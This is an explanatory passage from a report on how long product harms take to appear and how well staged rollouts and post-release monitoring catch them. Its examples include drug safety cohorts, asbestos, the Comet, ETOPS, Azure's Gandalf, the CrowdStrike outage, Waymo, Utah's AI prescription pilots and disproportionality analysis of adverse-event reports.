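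That figure understates the risk, because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years when the study ended. A problem that takes ten years to appear could not yet have been seen in a drug approved in 1998. Lasser and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method. For each period after approval, it calculates the share of drugs still under observation that got through without a new boxed warning or a withdrawal, then multiplies these shares together to estimate the chance of getting through all the periods. By this method, a new drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years, and a 4% chance of withdrawal.

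Half of the 81 changes in the study came within seven years of a drug's introduction, but half of the withdrawals came within two. One likely reason is that a side effect bad enough to justify withdrawal is also hard to miss. After the study, *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2002), a consumer newsletter, extended its advice on waiting before taking a new drug from five years to seven, though about half of the changes would still come after that. The FDA responded that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

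Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of first events fell between 2.5 and 6.0 years. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications (public notices about a risk) and 3 withdrawals.

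Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, looked at 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Accelerated approval lets patients have a drug for a serious disease based on indirect evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. By April 2025, 36 of the drugs (69%) had been the subject of safety actions, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Two of the 52 had a safety-related withdrawal.

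| Study | Drugs | Events counted | Drugs affected | Timing | Safety withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | Boxed warnings and withdrawals | 10% (20% estimated over 25 years) | Half of all changes within 7 years | 16 |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety communications | 32% | Median of 4.2 years to first event | 3 |
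| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary label warnings | 69% | Median of 2.2 years to first action | 2 |

Much of the difference between the studies in the table comes from what the researchers counted, not from drugs becoming more dangerous or their problems appearing sooner. As a BMJ blog post points out, Downing and colleagues left out ordinary label changes. Most of the actions on the cancer drugs were of this kind, with new entries under "warnings and precautions" for 33 of the 52 drugs. Without these changes, at most 12 drugs remain (six with boxed warnings, four with safety communications and two with withdrawals), or 23%. Fricker, reporting on Downing's study, gives 21.4% for its cancer and blood-disease drugs, so the two groups look much alike by roughly the same definition.

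An even broader definition can give a very different figure. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) counted early halts to trials and large lawsuits as well as regulators' actions. It found "major safety concerns" with 86% of the successful treatments in its review, but that was six of only seven treatments.

The timing figures aren't comparable either. Lasser and colleagues timed every change, while the later two studies timed only the first event for each drug. Length of follow-up matters too, since nobody could yet have seen a problem in the tenth year of a cancer drug approved in 2020. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), by Lasser and others, covers 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. Half of all boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, The Hospitalist reports.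 Longer follow-up probably explains part of the increase from seven years to twelve.

Withdrawals are at least easier to define, and they are rare in every cohort. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%), 19 of them for safety reasons. But Nardinelli and Vernon (2006) argue in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* that withdrawals are a poor measure of safety because they are so rare and can depend on things other than the drug's risks. The low numbers could mean either that most problems found after approval can be managed with a warning or that regulators are reluctant to remove a drug.

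### Failures in early service

Engineers often expect trouble at the start. The bathtub curve, a standard idea in reliability engineering, describes a failure rate that begins high, falls to a low, steady level, and rises again as parts wear out. The early fall can happen without anyone learning anything. If one unit in a hundred has a bad weld that breaks within the first hundred hours, the failure rate will drop after that because the bad units have already failed.

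Design errors can also show up immediately. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about forty seconds into its flight in 1996, and SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed on its first three launches, from 2006 to 2008, before reaching orbit on its fourth. A rocket design meets nearly all the stresses it will ever face on its first flight. New generations of jet airliner have also tended to have their highest accident rates in their first years of service, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came within two years of that model's introduction. Early accident rates are uncertain because they are based on few flights, and a single crash in the first 200,000 gives a rate of five per million. Even so, these cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that serious problems usually take years to appear.

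The Comet's fault was a form of ageing, yet it appeared early. The first Comets began carrying passengers in May 1952. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the manufacturer expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights. The two aircraft that broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954 had made 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

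In 1953 De Havilland's engineers tested the Comet for fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a section of its cabin. The metal cracked at the corner of a window after about 16,000 cycles, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin. But the engineers had already used the same section for strength tests, at up to twice the normal pressure. Those tests had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue, an effect known as cold-working. The Comets in airline service had never had that treatment. After the crashes, investigators put a used Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 it had actually flown.

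Since the damage depended on the number of flights, a staged release might have revealed it more safely if one aircraft, or preferably an unused fuselage in a test tank, had gone through many more real or simulated flights than the rest of the fleet. Simply flying the whole fleet for longer was the wrong precaution. After the first crash, the airline stopped flying Comets while engineers modified every part they thought might have caused it, but they did not suspect fatigue of the fuselage. Comets went back into service on 23 March 1954 with the cause still unknown, and a second one broke up sixteen days later.

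A serious problem can appear soon after a product's release but still after many people have used it. Lasser and colleagues note that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998. Three of those drugs had been on sale for less than two years. A company that limits sales in the first two years could learn of a common side effect after exposing far fewer people, but it might only postpone the discovery of a rare one.

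### Harms that took decades

The strongest evidence for late harm comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case studies. In the chapter *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg describe three diseases with different delays. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually follows ten or more years of exposure. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after exposure begins. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years on average to appear, though a few months of exposure can cause it.

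This creates a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories gradually reduced the dust in the air, but researchers could not tell whether the new conditions were safe until enough workers had spent 20 years in them, and by then conditions had changed again. A 1964 conference paper on workers in the regulated areas of a British factory raised the possibility that the hazard had completely disappeared. The same problem arises whenever a company revises a product faster than its harms can develop, because the safety record always covers an older version.

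The delay was similar with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) dates the warning to June 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs thin the ozone layer. CFCs had by then been on sale for about four decades. That December they called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols. The United States imposed one in 1977, but the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to limit CFCs, came only in 1987. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, who discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, attributes the escape from worse damage to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

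These histories show that very long delays are possible, but not how common they are, because the agency chose cases in which people had wrongly believed something to be harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but report that no suitable examples emerged. Yet some scientific alarms are false. In the early 1970s, scientists feared that nitrogen oxides from supersonic airliners would deplete the ozone layer, a threat that later proved unfounded. A regulator facing a new warning can't use a collection of confirmed disasters to estimate how often such warnings are right.

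### The date of the warning and the date of the harm

All the drug cohorts measure when somebody acted, which may be long after the first patient was hurt. Lasser and colleagues found a clear example among the beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs. Stopping them suddenly can worsen heart disease. Timolol received a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three related drugs had no such warning. An analyst relying on the labels would record the same danger as appearing in three different years.

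Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, tried to separate the time taken to discover a side effect from the time taken to act on it. They searched the world literature for drugs withdrawn because of side effects, and for the first published report of each side effect. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to first report, three years from first report to first withdrawal, and ten years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians, unlike averages, need not add up.) Drugs whose side effects were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

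Onakpoya and colleagues' figure of ten years is much longer than the two years that Lasser and colleagues found for withdrawals, most likely because the two studies cover different drugs. Lasser's were all approved in the United States within a 25-year period, whereas Onakpoya's came from many countries and included products that had been in use for decades. Companies or regulators withdrew 179 of Onakpoya's 462 drugs in only one country, so the date of withdrawal depends on who is deciding as well as on the drug.

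Some problems may seem to appear later than they do because the first harms go unreported. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system, so a side effect could injure patients for some time before any doctor wrote about it.

The gap between warning and action was much longer for asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs, less than twenty years after large-scale mining began in Canada. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931,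 after a study found asbestosis in 66% of workers employed for at least twenty years, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years. Britain banned the last common form, white asbestos, in 1998.

Products can also leave the market before their problems have time to appear. Among the 52 cancer drugs, 33 later received full approval, and 26 of those gained new label warnings. Another 11 had their original approval withdrawn, almost always for reasons other than safety, and only 3 of those gained new warnings. Although the 11 may have been safer, the most obvious explanation is that once a drug loses its approval, fewer patients take it and the company has less reason to study it. This bias makes late problems look rarer than they would be if every product stayed in use.

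An analyst who starts with products in use today can make the opposite mistake. Such a list would omit every drug withdrawn in its first two years, so nearly all the remaining problems would look late. The three cohort studies avoid this error by starting from the date of approval and including drugs that later left the market.

### Late but foreseeable

A problem reported after release may have been visible before it. Lasser and colleagues give the example of alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. Trials had linked it to ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, before the FDA approved it in February 2000. The manufacturer withdrew it that November because of the same condition. In a statement issued with the study, co-author Sidney Wolfe gave the similar case of rapacuronium, an anaesthetic drug that left the market after five deaths from a tightening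 of the airways. Its trials had also shown this effect. Wolfe worked for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter drug regulation, and may have picked the most damning examples. Even so, the two cases show that some of the dangers counted as new in the cohorts had already appeared in trials.

Some evidence also suggests that more work before approval would have found more problems. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many safety events as others, and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times as many. In the 2014 study, drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up reviews had 26.7 boxed warnings or withdrawals per hundred drugs, compared with 21.2 before it, though the study could not establish that the law was the cause. However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, perhaps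 because the evidence for them was unusually clear.

Some late discoveries depend on whether anyone looks for problems. For 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, the further trials that the FDA demanded included a safety analysis, and 12 of those drugs later had a safety action. Of the other 39 drugs, 24 did. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses of drugs it already had doubts about, but we would also expect this difference if the less closely studied drugs had problems that nobody had yet found.

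The Comet is harder to classify. Repeated pressure tests on an unused cabin would probably have revealed the weakness, and de Havilland had the means to run them. But the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) notes that until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already in service, engineers had not realised that pressure cabins needed special precautions against fatigue. They knew by then that wings could fail from fatigue, and they tested the Comet's wings for it. The court concluded that the firm had followed good engineering practice and could not fairly be blamed. The failure was unforeseeable if "reasonable" means what a competent engineer would have done at the time, but not if it means what the available equipment could have shown. Regulators closed this gap in 1956 by requiring fatigue tests on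 a cabin not already used for strength tests.

Lateness is a poor guide to whether anyone could have foreseen a failure. The Comet broke up within two years of entering service, and its failure was arguably unforeseeable, while alosetron's danger was already in the trial records. Asbestos caused both foreseeable and unforeseeable harm. No plausible test in 1898 could have revealed a cancer that takes forty years to develop, and scientists did not firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma until 1960. But Deane had already described the damage to workers' lungs in 1898. Strict dust control to prevent that damage would also have prevented many of the later cancers, even though nobody yet knew about them.

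## What does staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

How much a staged release can reveal depends largely on how the developer designs the stages.

### The parts of a stage

A smaller stage limits the harm a failure can do, but it is also less likely to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, 300 uses without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Developers need more uses to detect that a new version has made an existing problem more common. Suppose 1% of computers crash each day, and an update raises that to 2%. Among 100 computers, this means about one extra crash a day, which developers couldn't distinguish from chance. Among 10,000, the daily count would rise from about 100 to about 200, and chance rarely moves a count of 100 by more than 20.

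A stage also has to last long enough for slow harms to appear, however many users it has. Early users need to resemble later ones, but volunteers, enthusiasts and a company's own staff often don't.

The developer then has to choose what to measure and set a rule for expanding or stopping, preferably in advance, because a launch date makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. Finally, the developer needs a way to roll back the release that still works after the product has failed. A company can usually restore the old version of a website in minutes, but some releases cannot be undone, such as an injection a patient has already received.

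### First doses in humans

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients, and in phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells called T cells. Two others received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six who received the antibody had headaches, pain and fever, and all then developed multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and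 parts of his fingers.

The first stage included only six people, but all six had received TGN1412 before the first man showed any symptoms, so the investigators could not use his reaction to protect the others. Waiting two hours after the first man's dose would probably have spared the other five. A British government expert group recommended giving a new high-risk drug to one person first and then waiting before dosing the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, and European regulators added both recommendations to their guidance in 2007. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' T cells lacked the molecule that TGN1412 acts on, which probably explains why the animal tests missed the danger.

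Staggered dosing protects people only from reactions that appear between one person's dose and the next. In a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, some volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams and others had taken 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. In January 2016 the next group began taking 50 milligrams a day. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning, before the investigators knew what was wrong with him, the other five were given their sixth dose. The man died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms. The investigators had seen no sign of these reactions in the earlier groups.

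### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Aviation regulators have used a common, mild failure to estimate the risk of a rare, severe one. From 1953 an American rule generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under a scheme called ETOPS. To qualify, each combination of aircraft and engine needed a service record. The guideline was no more than one in-flight engine shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit, and one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit. An airline also needed experience at 120 minutes before it could move to 180.

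Double engine failures are too rare to measure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count. At one shutdown per 50,000 hours, a twin-engine aircraft on a ten-hour flight has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of losing an engine. The other engine then has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. If the two failures are independent, both engines will fail on about one flight in 40 million.

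The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent, as it was in Butler and Finelli's analysis of redundant software. On 17 January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power as it approached Heathrow after a long, cold flight from Beijing. Ice had built up in the fuel system and then restricted the flow to each engine. The aircraft landed short of the runway and everyone survived. The 777 had been in service for more than twelve years, but counting single-engine shutdowns would have given little idea of the risk that both engines would lose power from the same cause.

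The 777 had also skipped the early steps. Boeing wanted airlines to fly it on long ocean routes immediately, so it proposed extra tests in place of years of service. These included 1,000 flights by a test aircraft and 3,000 simulated flights by an engine on the ground. The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, about a week before its first passenger flight.

The tests alone could not have shown that the engines met the standard. If the 1,000 flights had lasted three hours each without a shutdown, the upper bound on the shutdown rate would be about one per 2,000 engine hours, 25 times the permitted rate. The approval therefore relied heavily on engineering judgement and on what Boeing had learned from earlier aircraft. That judgement mostly held up, since the 777 has had a very good safety record. But in 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s, which had a different make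 of engine, off transatlantic routes because gearbox bearings were wearing out.

### Canary releases

Cloud software companies can complete a staged rollout in a few days. In a canary release, engineers install an update on a small group of machines and leave the old version on a similar group. While both groups handle ordinary traffic, a program compares their crashes, error rates and memory use. One such program, Kayenta, combines the measurements into a single score (SiliconANGLE, 2018). If the new version does about as well as the old one, the engineers install it on a larger group and repeat the comparison. Otherwise they send the traffic back to the machines running the old version.

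*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger system that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An update first goes through three environments, called stage, canary and pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the paired regions, and finally the other half.

It is hard to tell which update caused a fault. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several. Machines also fail for unrelated reasons, such as faulty hardware. Gandalf first looks for faults that are far more frequent than the previous 30 days would predict. Each fault then counts as a vote to blame any update that the machine received shortly before it, and as a veto on blaming any update that came shortly after it, so an update that arrived when a fault was already common gets many vetoes. Gandalf also checks whether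 the fault is concentrated on machines that received the update. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the rollout.

One part of the system analyzes data from the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. Another analyzes the past 30 days of data and takes about three hours. Most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within an hour, but in one case the system detected a fault more than 32 hours after the rollout began.

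Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's host machines and customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one in thirteen of its alarms was false. It blocked 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached the main production regions. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall. Recall is normally the share of all real problems that a system catches, but here 100% means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller problems could have got through.

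The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall across more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 known problems. That would normally count as a recall of about 95%. The higher figure seems to be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing. Either result is impressive, but the lower one is the better guide for a developer deciding how far to trust such a system.

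People can still overrule the system. In one case, Gandalf blocked an update in the canary regions because of faults in another service. The team that owned the update said, based on past experience, that it had not caused the faults, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf blocked it again in the pilot regions. The team then investigated properly and found that its update was the cause. A fix was already in place when customers in the pilot regions reported the problem.

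Delayed faults can also lead Gandalf to flag the wrong update. One faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. When a customer later installed a different update that used the folder, Gandalf identified the second update as the cause of the failure.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations running critical services.

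CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of an attack, and several times a day the company sends it new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch dating from February. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests, and in the first few updates that used this type, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The July update had a specific entry in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

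CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). But computers that kept crashing could not easily download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and customers took days to recover. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

A first stage of a thousand machines would almost certainly have caught this fault, because it crashed computers soon after reaching them. Staged rollout would not have caught the underlying mismatch any earlier, because a successful rollout is weak evidence about the parts of a system that it never exercises. Several updates of the same type had already reached customers without trouble, but none of them used the 21st field, so releasing them in stages would have made no difference.

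CrowdStrike had tested new versions of the Falcon program extensively, but it regarded the frequent updates that help Falcon detect attacks as configuration data, not code. It now sends these updates to a small group first and then to progressively larger groups, collecting data for a time at each step. It also lets customers choose when to receive them, but customers who wait for an update remain exposed to the attack it is meant to detect.

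### Robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis usually expand city by city, because streets, weather and local driving habits differ. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later moved into San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The cars would slow or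 stop for a bus and then sometimes drive past it.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had corrected the software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

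Regulators learned of the problem only after Waymo had driven for years and expanded to several cities. The fault may need a lot of driving to appear, or cars in the earlier cities may have passed school buses without anyone reporting it. It is also impossible to tell how much the correction helped, because NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and that total would have to be compared with the miles driven. If a fleet drives twice as far, halving the incident rate leaves the number of incidents unchanged.

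A clearer effect of scale came in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Testing a few cars at a few dark junctions would not have revealed this problem, because there would have been enough workers to answer their requests.

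### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah illustrates how much a carefully staged release can establish. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. The pilot has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement.

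| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length | Upper bound on failure rate if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or case that the AI passes on | None given | Depends on numbers and reporting |

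The reports differ on some details. For instance, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

The bounds come from the rule of three, and the second is slightly too low. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so a lack of injuries reflects the safety of the AI and two physicians working together. Only about 400 of the first 500 patients will have used the AI without that protection, so the second bound should be closer to 0.75%.

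To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These rules will catch a tool that is often wrong, but they are less useful for rare harms. If the tool seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of no such injuries among 500 patients. The agreement rule is also fairly loose. If physicians disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

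Another Utah pilot, run by Legion, has a stricter rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and the rate must exceed 99%.

These percentages depend on how the company measures agreement. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic used an AI to renew existing prescriptions. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician reviewed them. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95% rule. A second opinion may correct a physician's mistake, but reviewing only the disagreements can make the AI look better than it is, because no one would recheck the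 cases where the first physician wrongly agreed with the AI.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, with no reports of serious safety incidents. The state's Medical Licensing Board nonetheless challenged the pilot, arguing that the board was better placed to judge whether renewing a prescription met the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the policy office declined to suspend the pilot. The two public bodies disagreed about whether the pilot should continue, even though it had written stages and monthly data.

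### Late harms, later users and effects of scale

Nolla's minimum of 12 weeks for the first two stages should be long enough to notice skin irritation, though acne treatments often take two or three months to work. It would not reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. Lengthening every stage to cover every possible delay would make most products impossible to release. It is more practical to keep following early users after the next stage begins, so that the developer at least gets a warning before later users have used the product for as long.

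Later users can differ from early ones in ways that nobody thought to record. The most common problems Gandalf caught included incompatibilities that arose when engineers tested an update on the newest hardware or software and then sent it to older machines. Some updates passed in every preliminary environment and failed only in a region with unusual settings. A developer can partly deal with this by choosing a varied group of early users. The adults in Nolla's pilot have chosen to use an app for mild or moderate acne, so their results may not apply to people with other skin conditions or to those who would normally see a doctor.

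Some effects appear only when a release is large. In November 2020 Amazon added a modest number of servers to part of its cloud service in Virginia. Each server kept a connection to every other one, so the addition pushed the whole group past an operating system limit and caused an outage that lasted most of the day. In medicine, a few hundred prescriptions for an antibiotic have little effect on bacterial resistance, but millions can make the drug less useful for everyone. Engineers can sometimes simulate a full load before they expand. Otherwise they can only enlarge the release slowly and watch for quantities approaching a limit.

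### Missing comparisons

Many of these schemes include good comparisons within a stage. Phase 3 trials usually have a control group, and a canary release compares machines running the new and old versions at the same time. But there is much less evidence about whether staging itself prevents harm, because hardly anyone has compared products released in stages with similar products released all at once.

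Engines improved greatly while regulators were extending the ETOPS limits, so the gradual extensions alone can't explain the good record of twin-engine flights. Li and colleagues found that rollout time fell by more than half after Microsoft adopted Gandalf, but they don't give a similar before-and-after comparison for outages. The 155 failures Gandalf caught are strong evidence that it prevented some harm, but engineers or simpler monitoring tools might have caught many of them too.

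CrowdStrike changed from unstaged to staged updates, so its record before and after could in principle be compared, but disasters of that size are too rare for the comparison to show much soon. Suppose the company had sent out three updates a day for ten years, or about 11,000 in all, and one had caused a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that the disaster rate under staging was below one in 11,000, it would need about 33,000 staged updates without another disaster, which would take thirty years at three a day.

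## How well does monitoring find problems nobody was looking for?

Microsoft's Gandalf could stop a bad update within minutes because Azure's machines record their own errors. Drug regulators rarely have such automatic records and mostly depend on someone noticing that a patient is ill, suspecting the drug, and sending in a report.

### Reports and record searches

Passive reporting means waiting for people to describe what went wrong. Doctors report suspected side effects, pilots report close calls, and software users report bugs. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run, accepts reports from anyone. Vaccine manufacturers must report every adverse event they hear about, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and families.

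In active surveillance, investigators search existing hospital or insurer records to check whether harm is more common among people who used the product.

People file passive reports only when they suspect that a product caused harm. One alert doctor can report a problem that no investigator had thought of, but harms that look like ordinary illness tend to go unreported. A record search can find those harms, though the investigator usually has to decide beforehand which ones to count. Unlike reports, records also show how many people used the product without trouble.

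### The proportional reporting ratio

Without knowing how many people took a drug, an analyst can't calculate how often it causes harm. But the analyst can check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to do this with the British database of suspected side effects. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

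| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 8 of the new drug's 200 reports (4%) and 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for all other drugs (1%). The proportional reporting ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. If the new drug were like the others, the regulator would expect about two reports of liver failure instead of eight.

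Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The value in this example is about 15, so the result counts as a signal.

A computer can repeat the calculation for every pair of drug and reaction in the database, including pairs nobody has thought about. Evans and colleagues tried this on 15 new drugs with many reports and got 481 signals. About 70% were already known side effects, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about five per drug, needed further evaluation.

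A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. A drug for hepatitis will attract reports of liver failure because its users already have liver disease. News coverage can prompt doctors to report one reaction and not others. The ratio can also hide a real problem. If the new drug in the table also had 600 reports of rash, liver failure would make up only 8 of 800 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though just as many people had suffered liver failure.

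Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, therefore treat the ratio as a first screen, after which someone with clinical training has to read the individual reports. They complain that many published papers skip this step and present ratios as if they measured risk. The FDA similarly warns that a drug's presence on its public list of potential signals doesn't mean the agency has found that the drug carries the risk.

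### Under-reporting

Most side effects never reach a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many the official system had received. In the median study, 94% were missing, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were under-reported somewhat less, with a median of 85% missing in 19 studies of particular drugs and serious reactions.

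If doctors reported the same small share of every reaction to every drug, the proportional reporting ratio would stay the same, because every number in the table would shrink by the same factor. But a rare failure might never be reported. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses. A million uses would produce about ten failures, and if people report 6% of them, the expected number of reports is 0.6. The chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%.

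| Share of failures reported | Expected reports after a million uses | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.8 | 83% | 27% |
| 6% | 0.6 | 45% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because Evans and colleagues required three reports for a signal. If 6% of failures were reported, a 95% chance of getting three reports would take about 10.5 million uses, and about 105 failures would happen during those uses.

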